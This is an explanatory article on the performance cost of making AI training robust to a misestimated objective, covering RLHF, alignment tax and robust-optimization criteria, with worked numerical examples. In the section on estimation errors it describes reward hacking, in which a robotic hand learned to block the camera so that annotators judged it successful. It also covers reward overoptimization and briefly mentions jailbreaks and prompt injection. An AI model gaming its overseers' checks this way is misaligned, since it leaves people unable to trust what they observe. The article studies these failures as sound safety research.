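# Measuring the performance cost of robustness to uncertainty about the objective

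## Why guarding against a wrong objective can cost performance

The performance cost of robustness to objective uncertainty is the performance a developer gives up by training an AI system to do acceptably under several plausible accounts of what people want, rather than as well as possible under the most likely one. Most of the evidence on this cost comes from operations research, reinforcement learning on fixed data, and the training of large language models. The size of the cost matters because developers will probably not use a safer method if it reduces performance too much.

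An objective here is a function that scores behaviour, and training adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well. A chess programmer can write this function down as one point for a win and none for a loss. Nobody can write down such a function for "a good answer to this question", so developers estimate it from evidence about people's preferences. The developer's single best estimate is the nominal objective. Any candidate for the true objective, including the nominal objective, is a reward hypothesis.

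### Estimating an objective from human feedback

For language models, the usual way to make the estimate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the policy. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the policy is the language model and the actions are its responses.

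Feedback mostly consists of comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers the longer answer, and that preference becomes one data point.

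The reward model is typically a pretrained language model whose output layer engineers have replaced with one that produces a single number. To fit it, they assume that the chance of a person preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, given prompt $x$, depends only on the difference between the two rewards (the Bradley–Terry model):

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

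If two responses to a prompt have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being chosen. A difference of one gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of two gives it an 88% chance. Training selects the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Adding ten to every reward for a prompt would change none of these probabilities, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

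In the last step the developer trains the language model to earn high reward, usually minus a penalty for straying from a reference model, the one that training started from:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the reference model. For a given prompt it is

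$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when each response has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely produced. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the divergence of this method as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 0.6 nats for the best of four and 5.9 nats for the best of a thousand. They also warn against using KL to compare different methods of optimization, because reinforcement learning took a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve performance and to make it deteriorate.

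The reward model can be wrong because the human feedback it learns from is flawed. Annotators get tired, see only part of the situation, or reward a confident mistake. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. People also disagree, so researchers must define "what people want" before they can estimate it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it as the average reward over the population of users, which is a modelling choice.

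### Why optimizing an estimate brings out its errors

An estimate can be accurate on average and still mislead whoever maximizes it. Call the learned score the proxy reward. Researchers can rarely observe the true objective, so in experiments they use a separate and usually stronger score, the gold reward, to stand in for it. Suppose that the proxy reward $\hat X$ equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ with mean zero, and that both follow a normal distribution. A response with a very high proxy reward then probably owes part of its score to luck. By the formula of Gao and colleagues, a response with proxy reward $s$ has an expected gold reward of

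$$\mu + \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2}\,(s-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average gold reward, and $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$ are the variances of the gold reward and the noise.

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, a response that scores three points above average on the proxy will, on average, score only one and a half points above average on the gold reward. This shortfall grows as selection on the proxy gets stronger.

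Under the formula, noise of this kind makes the gold reward lower than the proxy reward predicts, but the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does. Yet in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Either the noise had a different distribution from the one the formula assumes, or some other mechanism was at work. One possible mechanism is extrapolation. Wang and colleagues point out that optimization changes which responses the model produces, and therefore which responses the reward model has to score. The reward model may have been trained on few or no comparisons of such responses.

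Casper and colleagues describe a different kind of error. People judged a simulated robotic hand from two-dimensional images while it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of toward the object. The annotators could not tell the difference, and more labels from the same camera angle would not have helped.

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. A developer who watches only the proxy reward sees steady progress. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the problem persists in methods that drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on preferences.

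More data postpones the trouble, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as choosing among many responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Given $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, they prove that the expected gain over the starting model is at most

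$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, the data cannot support further movement, and pushing on risks overoptimization. Because of the logarithm, each further nat of supported movement takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. If real training behaves like this model, no affordable amount of feedback makes the estimate safe to maximize without limit.

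### Choosing for the least favourable hypothesis

The KL penalty keeps the estimated objective and limits how strongly training optimizes it. A developer can also change the objective itself by collecting the reward hypotheses that the evidence has not ruled out into an uncertainty set, scoring each policy by the hypothesis that gives it the lowest value, and choosing the policy with the highest score. Wang and colleagues build such a set by treating the learned rewards for all possible responses to a prompt as a vector and including every reward vector within a distance $\delta$ of it. Setting $\delta$ to zero means trusting the reward model completely, and increasing it allows for larger errors in the model.

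An everyday case has the same structure. A host must book dinner for a visitor. A colleague thinks that the visitor loves very hot food but may be mixing up two people, and the other person cannot stand it. The host rates three restaurants out of ten under each hypothesis:

| Restaurant | Visitor loves hot food | Visitor cannot stand it | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Italian | 6 | 7 | 6 |
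| Mild noodle bar | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The host books the Sichuan restaurant if they go by the colleague's best guess, and the Italian one if they guard against both hypotheses. Booking the Italian restaurant raises the worst-case value from 2 to 6, a protection of four points, but lowers the score on the best guess from 9 to 6, a nominal cost of three points.

The nominal cost cannot be negative, because the Sichuan restaurant is by definition the best choice on the colleague's guess. (Training a neural network is an imperfect search, so the measured value can still be negative.) The true cost, which is the same loss judged by the visitor's real taste, can be negative. For example, if the visitor cannot stand hot food, the cautious booking gains five points. A robust method's lower score on the proxy reward is therefore not enough to tell whether the method made anything worse.

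### Uncertainty about the world, and attacks on inputs

The host could know the visitor's taste exactly and still not know whether the Sichuan restaurant will be full. This is uncertainty about the world, which reinforcement learning treats separately from uncertainty about the objective. In the standard definition, which Liu and colleagues use, a decision problem has states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after an action), a reward function, and a discount on later rewards. Making a policy robust to errors in the transition probabilities does not protect it against a wrong reward function.

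RLHF often treats each prompt as independent and the whole response as a single action. This leaves little uncertainty about how actions lead to new states, so most of the uncertainty is about the reward. The simplification fits a chatbot answering one question better than an agent that takes hundreds of steps on a computer. For the agent, both kinds of uncertainty matter, and a measured loss in performance may come from guarding against either.

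Attacks on inputs are a separate problem. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its constraints, and a prompt injection hides instructions in text that the model reads. Casper and colleagues report that RLHF has not made models robust to either. The attacker is a real person choosing the input, unlike the least favourable hypothesis, which is only part of a calculation. Even a perfectly specified reward function would not guarantee good behaviour on an input unlike anything in training. The performance lost by hardening a model against such attacks is therefore poor evidence of how much is lost by hedging its objective.

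### What three literatures measure

Operations research, the study of planning and allocation problems, uses the term "price of robustness" for the nominal cost. This is how much worse the robust choice scores than the nominal optimum when both are judged by the nominal objective. In the dinner example, the difference is three points.

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of records, with no chance to try anything out. Its theorems usually bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy under the true reward. Suppose the visitor cannot stand hot food. The noodle bar would have scored 8 and the Italian restaurant scores 7, so the gap is one point. Every method has a gap like this, even one with no caution (the Sichuan booking has a gap of six), so the gap reflects missing information as well as the performance lost to caution.

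Studies of the alignment tax compare benchmark scores (results on fixed tests, such as sets of programming problems) with and without some step meant to make the model behave as intended. The host's equivalent would be to look up both restaurants on a review site and find 4.6 stars for one and 4.5 for the other. That difference doesn't depend on the colleague's guess or the visitor's taste. These studies also usually use a model with no alignment training as the baseline, whereas the nominal cost compares two ways of doing the training. A benchmark loss from ordinary RLHF may involve no hedging over objectives.

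So one dinner yields three points, one point and a tenth of a star, and none of these figures can be converted into another. A reader who finds "a cost of 2%" in one of these literatures needs to know what was compared, and on which score, before comparing it with a number from elsewhere.

### Origin and senses of "alignment tax"

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019, and notes that he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He posted the talk and its overview slide that October as *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019). In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah glossed the tax as extra technical cost for safety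 and said it applied to the slide's alignment branch, not its competence branch.

The idea covered more than performance from early on. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, which gives "safety tax" as a synonym, lists a February 2017 page by Yudkowsky about added development time. The entry also describes Christiano's distinction between paying the tax, for instance by persuading or coordinating developers, and reducing it through research.

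Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They tested models with and without a long prompt of example conversations in which an assistant behaves well. Under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", they reported that on programming tests the prompt hurt the smaller models and helped the two largest. They added that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance. Three months later, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), defined the tax as "an additional cost for aligning the model" and argued that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

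Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, later distinguished three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in capability relative to an unaligned baseline, and it can be negative. A development tax is the money, computing and researchers' effort that alignment takes. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a pretrained model fit for release. This was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time he wrote.

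Hedging over objectives can incur any of the three, with or without the others. For example, a developer who trains five reward models and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty has to do the extra training and run all five, even if the finished language model turns out no worse.

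## Defining the cost before measuring it

To measure what robustness costs, a developer compares two policies and has to decide which objective supplies the scores. Write $V(\pi, r)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$ under reward hypothesis $r$. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the uncertainty set, $r_0$ the nominal objective and $r^*$ the true one. The nominal optimum $\pi_0$ is the policy with the highest value under $r_0$, and the robust choice $\pi_R$ is whatever policy the developer picks by a robust method. Then

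$$\text{nominal cost} = V(\pi_0, r_0) - V(\pi_R, r_0)$$

$$\text{true cost} = V(\pi_0, r^*) - V(\pi_R, r^*)$$

$$\text{protection} = \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} V(\pi_R, r) - \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} V(\pi_0, r)$$

Nominal cost divided by protection is the price of each point of worst-case improvement.

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to clear old files off customers' computers. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that customers mainly want disk space (the Space hypothesis), a 15% chance that they want to find things more easily (Order), and a 5% chance that they care most about never losing an old file (Keepsake). The Bold policy deletes whatever looks unused. Mixed deletes duplicates and archives the rest, and Cautious only makes a list for the customer to review.

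| Policy | Space (0.80) | Order (0.15) | Keepsake (0.05) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 40 | −200 | −200 |
| Mixed | 90 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Cautious | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Space is the nominal objective, so Bold is the nominal optimum. A developer who goes by worst-case value picks Cautious, which has a nominal cost of 50 points and a protection of 250, or 0.2 points of cost per point of protection. Mixed has a nominal cost of 10 points and a protection of 220, or about 0.05 per point. The overall ratio for Cautious is low, but choosing it over Mixed is a poor trade because it adds 40 points of cost and only 30 points of protection.

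### Why "free" and "expensive" can both be right

As in the restaurant example, the nominal cost cannot be negative but the true cost can, depending on which hypothesis is true:

| True cost of choosing | If Space is true | If Order is true | If Keepsake is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed instead of Bold | 10 | −20 | −220 | −6 |
| Cautious instead of Bold | 50 | −10 | −250 | 26 |

One researcher could correctly report that Mixed loses 10 points, and another that it gains 6 on average. Cautious loses 26 points on average, so at these probabilities its protection isn't worth the lost performance, though a customer with irreplaceable files would value that protection highly.

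Negative true costs also appear in simulations. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2007) describes a firm that must order stock before it knows demand. One ordering policy came from dynamic programming, which finds the best orders for an assumed probability distribution of demand. The other guarded against a set of possible demands. The two did about equally well when the assumed distribution was correct. When the planner knew only the mean and variance of demand, the robust policy did 10–13% better as demand grew more variable. A test under the assumed conditions would not have shown this benefit, and the same lesson applies when the uncertainty is about the objective rather than demand.

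### Two definitions of the price of robustness

Operations researchers define "price of robustness" in different ways. Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025), in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, use it to mean the nominal cost. Goerigk and Schöbel (2015), in *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, say it is usually defined as the robust choice's *worst-case* value divided by the nominal optimum's value under nominal conditions. By that definition, Mixed keeps 20 points out of 100 and Cautious keeps 50, so Mixed appears to have the higher price of robustness, even though its nominal cost is much lower.

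The two definitions agree when uncertainty affects only which options are allowed, not how they score. *A Fast Hybrid Primal Heuristic for Multiband Robust Capacitated Network Design* (2014) describes such a case, in which robustness reduces performance by ruling out some networks that would otherwise be acceptable. Each network's score is the same in every scenario, so its worst-case value is also its nominal value. Uncertainty about the objective does affect how options score, so the two definitions can give different figures, and anyone borrowing a figure from operations research should check which definition produced it.

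Schwientek and colleagues report the performance lost to robustness separately for each indicator, since a design may be much more expensive but no worse in quality. They also separate decisions that engineers must fix in advance, such as the size of a distillation column, from those that operators can change later, such as the temperature of a reactor. To calculate the loss, they hold the fixed decisions at their robust values and re-optimize the adjustable ones for the nominal scenario. The same method should apply to a file-clearing assistant that learns from a customer's first few answers. If the assistant soon finds out that the customer only wants space, it loses less performance in the nominal scenario than its opening behaviour suggests.

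### Four criteria applied to the same policies

Worst-case value is only one way of choosing among the three policies. Expected value weights each score by the probability of its hypothesis. Worst-case regret compares a policy with the best available policy under each hypothesis and takes the largest gap:

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', r) - V(\pi, r)\Big]$$

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies this criterion to uncertain reward functions. It describes the criterion as a game in which an adversary sees the policy, then picks the reward function under which that policy falls furthest behind the best alternative. The adversary picks Keepsake if the policy is Bold, since Cautious would have scored 250 points more, and Space if the policy is Cautious, since Bold would have scored 50 points more.

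The tail average, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean score over the worst given fraction of cases. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a formula that also works for a short list of hypotheses. With $q$ for the fraction and $(x)_+$ for the larger of $x$ and zero, it is

$$\max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma - \tfrac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma - V(\pi, r))_+\big]\Big)$$

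For Bold and the worst fifth ($q = 0.2$), the best $\sigma$ is 40. Only Keepsake falls below it, by 240 points with probability 0.05, so the average shortfall is 12. Dividing by 0.2 gives 60, and subtracting that from 40 gives −20. Averaging the worst fifth directly also gives −20, since Keepsake and Order together make up exactly a fifth of the probability.

| Criterion | Bold | Mixed | Cautious | Choice |
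|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 76 | 82 | 50 | Mixed |
| Worst-case value | −200 | 20 | 50 | Cautious |
| Worst-case regret (lower is better) | 250 | 30 | 50 | Mixed |
| Tail average, worst fifth | −20 | 50 | 50 | Mixed and Cautious tie |

Cautious and Mixed tie only when the developer averages over exactly the worst fifth. A developer who averages over a smaller fraction prefers Cautious, and one who averages over a larger fraction prefers Mixed. At 5% the tail average equals the worst-case value, and at 100% it equals the expected value. A simpler measure, value at risk, takes the score at the edge of the tail and ignores everything beyond it. For the worst fifth, it gives Bold a score of 100 because it leaves out the Keepsake disaster.

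Brown and colleagues object that worst-case choice is too conservative in practice. They mention a robot that avoids a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava, and a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Cautious has the same fault on a smaller scale. Compared with Mixed, it gives up 40 points under Space to gain 30 under a hypothesis one-sixteenth as likely.

Another weakness of worst-case value is that its choice can depend on an arbitrary constant when rewards are learned from comparisons. Such data fix only the differences between rewards, so the developer can add a constant to all the scores under one hypothesis. If the developer adds 250 to each Keepsake score, Bold scores 50 there, Mixed 270 and Cautious 300. The lowest score of each policy then comes from Space or Order, and worst-case value picks Mixed, with 60. Expected value and regret still rank the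 policies as before, but the tail average can also change its choice. One remedy is to measure every score relative to a common reference policy, and Brown and colleagues offer a version that subtracts the score of the person who demonstrated the task. All four criteria still need a common unit across hypotheses, and preference data alone may not supply one.

A policy's regret depends on which other policies the developer has thought of. If nobody had proposed Bold, the worst-case regret of Cautious would fall from 50 to 40, even though Cautious would behave the same way.

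### How much one hypothesis can decide

Expected value favours Mixed over Bold by six points, and that lead depends on Keepsake. Let its probability be $p$ and keep the other two hypotheses at their original odds of 16 to 3. The expected values are then

$$\text{Bold: } 90.5 - 290.5\,p \qquad \text{Mixed: } 85.3 - 65.3\,p$$

A developer who maximizes expected value should delete everything that looks unused if the probability $p$ of Keepsake is below about 2.3%, and choose Mixed if $p$ is between 2.3% and 54%. Cautious is better than Mixed only above 54%.

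Now suppose that the developer never thought of Keepsake, or dismissed it as far-fetched. The others keep their odds, with Space at 84% and Order at 16%:

| Criterion | Choice with Keepsake | Choice without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Mixed | Bold (90.5 against 85.3 and 50) |
| Worst-case value | Cautious | Mixed (60 against 40 and 50) |
| Worst-case regret | Mixed | Mixed (10 against 20 and 50) |
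| Tail average, worst fifth | Mixed and Cautious tie | Mixed (66 against 53 and 50) |

The nominal cost of worst-case choice drops from 50 to 10, and its protection drops from 250 to 20, although the algorithm, the policies and the scores under the remaining hypotheses have not changed. Two papers may therefore report nominal costs of 10 and 50 and differ only in whether they include one improbable hypothesis.

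### Choosing when no probabilities are defensible

Expected value and the tail average both need the figures 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which a developer may not have. The best-known case for doing without them is Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986). It starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, in which people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns, each holding 100 balls. Urn A has 50 red and 50 black, and urn B has red and black in unknown proportions. People are typically indifferent between the colours but would rather bet on urn A. No probabilities fit this pattern, because preferring urn A for both colours would mean that red and black each have less than an even chance in urn B, and those two chances must add up to one.

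Gilboa and Schmeidler adopt the explanation that people know too little about urn B to form a single prior (an assignment of probabilities), so they consider a set of priors and value each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. If the share of red balls in urn B could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a $100 bet on either colour in urn B is worth $30 by this rule, and one on urn A is worth $50 (treating dollars as utility).

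They prove that a person's preferences follow this rule exactly when they satisfy certain axioms. Most of these are standard, and the two distinctive ones are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two options with the same sure outcome never reverses a preference between them. Uncertainty aversion requires that, if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. This is attractive because, for example, someone who bets on urn B by tossing a fair coin to choose the colour wins half the time whatever the urn contains.

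The theorem supports Cautious only for some sets of priors. It takes the minimum over *priors*, whereas worst-case value takes the minimum over hypotheses. The two coincide only if the set includes a prior that gives Keepsake probability 1. Suppose the developer is confident only that the probability of Keepsake lies between 1% and 10%, with the other odds unchanged. The lowest expected values are then 61 for Bold, 79 for Mixed and 50 for Cautious, so the rule picks Mixed. Cautious can win only if the set contains a prior that gives Keepsake at least 25%, however the remaining probability is divided.

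The tail average is a rule of the same kind. Averaging over the worst fifth is equivalent to letting an adversary multiply the probability of any hypothesis by up to five, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. This raises the probability of Keepsake from 5% to exactly 25%, which is why Mixed and Cautious tie.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians hold that a decision-maker should represent every uncertainty with probabilities. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, trace the usual argument for this view to the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage. According to that argument, even someone who does not know the probabilities should adopt some, because no other way of choosing satisfies the axioms.

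The axiom in dispute is the sure-thing principle, by which consequences that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, illustrate a violation with an urn of 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone who dislikes unknown odds would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow", although the only change is that yellow now pays in both bets. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that over a series of decisions such a person will do things most economists consider absurd, such as letting money already spent sway a later choice, or avoiding free information. Their critique does not cover minimax regret. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, answers that these results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when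 probabilities are unknown.

The economist Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, adds that someone who applies the maxmin rule separately to each of a series of choices can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. He would still keep the calculation as a way to generate a prior, which the decision-maker can inspect and discard if it makes no sense. For the file-clearing assistant, choosing Cautious makes sense to a Bayesian only if Keepsake has a probability of at least 25%, five times the developer's estimate. If Space and Order keep their original odds relative to each other, Keepsake needs a probability of at least 54%. If the developer finds those figures ridiculous, that is a good reason to reject Cautious. Otherwise, the developer should revise the 5% estimate.

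Gilboa and Marinacci object that the axioms require a probability but don't specify which one. They entered the same medical details for a 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart-disease risk and got answers between 25% and 53%. Doctors have seen many patients with heart disease, but a developer has no comparable record of how often a reward hypothesis like Keepsake turns out to be true. If the 5% should be 2.5%, Mixed is still ahead of Bold, but by less than half a point.

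The dispute matters less for the assistant than its intensity suggests. With the original odds between Space and Order, the maxmin rule selects Mixed for any Keepsake range whose upper end is between 2.3% and 54%, and the Bayesian, who assigns Keepsake 5%, also selects Mixed. The two sides disagree only when the developer cannot put a modest upper bound on the probability of disaster. Worst-case choice is easiest to defend in that situation, but its nominal cost is also likely to be high.

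### What a measurement has to state

The baseline should be described first, because the measured cost depends on it. Brown and colleagues note that methods which infer rewards from demonstrations often optimize either the most probable reward function or the average one. The 50-point cost of Cautious uses the most probable one as the nominal objective. If the developer uses the average of the three hypotheses instead, Mixed becomes the nominal optimum with 82 points. The nominal cost of Cautious then falls to 32, but its protection falls from 250 to 30, so the cost exceeds the protection. Comparisons between two robust methods can also mislead. Goerigk and Schöbel found that most such studies include plain worst-case optimization as a baseline and, unsurprisingly, report that a method tailored to the application does better.

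A study should also list the members of the uncertainty set and the reasons for including them, because protection is guaranteed only if the true objective is in the set. A larger set tends to increase both protection and performance cost, so neither figure means much without the other. Sims complains that economists who made monetary policy "robust" guarded against small errors in a model's coefficients while taking for granted larger matters, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run. Developers are tempted to do the same, because random noise in a reward model is easier to write down than a failure that no annotator noticed.

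The report should also state the criterion and the range of policies the method could choose from. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on humanitarian logistics, argues that the price of robustness comes from the network and the data and is not intrinsic to robust methods. Planners can choose a resilient route at little cost when many routes deliver supplies almost equally fast, but the price is high when there are few alternatives. Similarly, removing Mixed from the file-clearing example raises the nominal cost of using worst-case regret from 10 to 50, because the criterion then picks Cautious. The tutorial advises planners to always evaluate the price for their own problem, which is sound advice for developers too.

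Estimating true cost requires a measure of true value. In experiments this is usually a gold reward, which may miss the same things the proxy misses. If the people who provide the gold reward never check whether a deleted file mattered, their scores will resemble the Space column even when Keepsake is true. The study will then report a true cost of about 10 for Mixed when the real figure is −220. Even with a good measure of true value, Goerigk and Schöbel see no "golden rule" for evaluating a robust solution fairly, since the nominal conditions may never occur.

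Finally, the robust and nominal methods need comparable effort. Suppose a team tries twenty settings for its robust method and one for the nominal method, whose training stops at 88 points under Space instead of the attainable 100. Mixed, which scores 90, then appears to have a nominal cost of −2. A negative measurement like this is a sign of noise or an undertrained baseline.

Equal computing power is harder to define. If the robust method uses five reward models, the nominal method could maximize the average of the same five, which isolates the effect of the criterion. Or it could use the same amount of computing power on one larger reward model, which is the better comparison for a developer deciding what to build. The measured performance gap can depend on which baseline is used, so researchers should report their choice.

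## Choosing how much error to guard against

A developer who guards against larger errors usually gives up more nominal value. The loss in nominal value is therefore a curve, and any single figure is one point on it. Operations researchers have studied the shape of this curve for decades, starting at the end where the loss is largest.

### From full protection to a budget

A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of decision variables while keeping other weighted sums, such as total weight or total spending, within limits. The coefficients in these sums are often estimates. In 1973 A. L. Soyster published *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, a technical note on what to do about this. Suppose that a constraint has $n$ uncertain coefficients, and that coefficient $j$ has the estimate $\bar a_j$ and can be off by at most $d_j$.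 Soyster's approach requires the constraint to hold even if every coefficient takes its worst value at once:

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \sum_j d_j |x_j| \le b$$

A haulier who knows each parcel's weight to within 10% would load the truck as if every parcel were 10% heavier than its label. The truck would never be overloaded, but it would nearly always leave below its weight limit, because some parcels are lighter than their labels.

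Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, keep the same ranges but let only a chosen number of coefficients, the budget $\Gamma$, go wrong together. The second sum then covers only the $\Gamma$ coefficients whose errors would do the most harm:

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \max_{|S|\le \Gamma}\ \sum_{j\in S} d_j |x_j| \le b$$

A budget of zero gives the nominal problem and a budget of $n$ gives Soyster's. A standard duality argument replaces the maximum with a few extra variables and linear constraints, so the protected problem is still a linear program.

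If no more than $\Gamma$ coefficients are wrong, the constraint always holds. If more are wrong, it can fail, but when the errors are independent and symmetric around the estimates the probability of failure is at most

$$e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}$$

The bound is this favourable because independent errors mostly cancel. The typical size of their total grows with $\sqrt n$, while the worst case grows with $n$. A budget that achieves a given bound is therefore a smaller share of a longer constraint:

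| Uncertain coefficients | Budget for a 1% bound | Share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 96% |
| 29 | 16.3 | 56% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 303 | 3% |

Bertsimas and Sim's own examples follow this pattern. In their knapsack problem, a solver picks from 200 items of uncertain weight to get the most value under a weight limit. The best selection is worth 5,592 if the estimated weights are right. Full protection lowers this to 5,283, a nominal cost of 5.5%. A budget of about 37 costs only 1.54% and keeps the probability of exceeding the limit below 0.57%. (They get that figure from a tighter bound. The simple formula gives about 3% for the same budget.)

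PILOT4, a standard test problem for linear-programming software, has at most 29 uncertain entries in any constraint. Its performance loss stays near 7% under any strict bound on violations, because the budget must then cover most of the entries, which loses nearly as much performance as covering all of them.

### Moving the uncertainty out of the objective

So far the errors have been in the constraints, whereas a developer worries about errors in the objective. A small change of form makes the same method apply. Instead of maximizing $\sum_j c_j x_j$ with uncertain $c_j$, the planner maximizes a new variable $t$ subject to

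$$t - \sum_j c_j x_j \le 0$$

The variable $t$ is a promised value, and violating the constraint means delivering less than the promise. Suppose that a reward function is a weighted sum of features of a response, such as accuracy and brevity. Let $\bar w_j$ be the estimated weight of feature $j$, $d_j$ its largest error, and $\phi_j(\pi)$ the average amount of the feature that policy $\pi$ produces. The developer then maximizes

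$$\sum_j \bar w_j \phi_j(\pi) - \max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\ \sum_{j\in S} d_j |\phi_j(\pi)|$$

The first term is nominal value. The second is a penalty on policies that depend heavily on a few uncertain weights.

Bertsimas and Sim's portfolio problem has an uncertain objective of this kind. An investor divides money among 150 stocks. Stock $i$ has an expected return of $1.15 + i/3000$, where 1.2 means a gain of 20%, and its actual return can differ from this by up to about $0.0236\sqrt i$, so stocks with higher expected returns are also riskier. With no protection, the investor puts everything into stock 150, for a mean return of 1.200 and a lowest simulated return of 0.911. With a protection budget of 5, the investor spreads the money over nearly 90 stocks. The mean falls to 1.184 and the lowest simulated return rises to 1.093, a gain of about 11 points in the lowest return for each point of mean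 return given up.

Larger budgets bring in the remaining stocks. Then, at a budget of about 40, the solution switches to holding only stock 1, which has the lowest expected return, 1.150, but can never return less than 1.127. Compared with the portfolio at a budget of 5, this one gives up another 0.034 of expected return to raise the lowest possible return by 0.034. An investor who assumes that every stock will do as badly as it can has no reason to diversify, even though diversification is the form of protection that gives up the least expected return.

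### Why the first steps are cheap

The portfolio suggests that a little robustness costs much less per point than a lot. Calculus explains when to expect this. Let $V(x)$ be the nominal value of a decision $x$, with its maximum at $x_0$, and let the planner move a small distance $\epsilon$ in direction $u$:

$$V(x_0+\epsilon u) = V(x_0) + \epsilon\,\nabla V(x_0)\cdot u + \tfrac12\epsilon^2\, u^\top H u + \dots$$

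where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. At a smooth maximum away from any boundary, the slope $\nabla V(x_0)$ is zero, so the loss is proportional to $\epsilon^2$. The variance of the result is usually not at its own minimum there, so it falls in proportion to $\epsilon$. Halving the step halves the reduction in variance but cuts the loss to a quarter.

For instance, let $x$ run from 0, the nominal optimum, to 1, a choice whose result does not depend on the uncertain quantity at all. If the mean is $100-20x^2$ and the standard deviation is $30(1-x)$, the curve looks like this:

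| $x$ | Loss of mean value | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 75% |
| 1 | 20 | 100% |

The first 36% of the variance costs less than a point to remove, and the last 25% costs 15 points.

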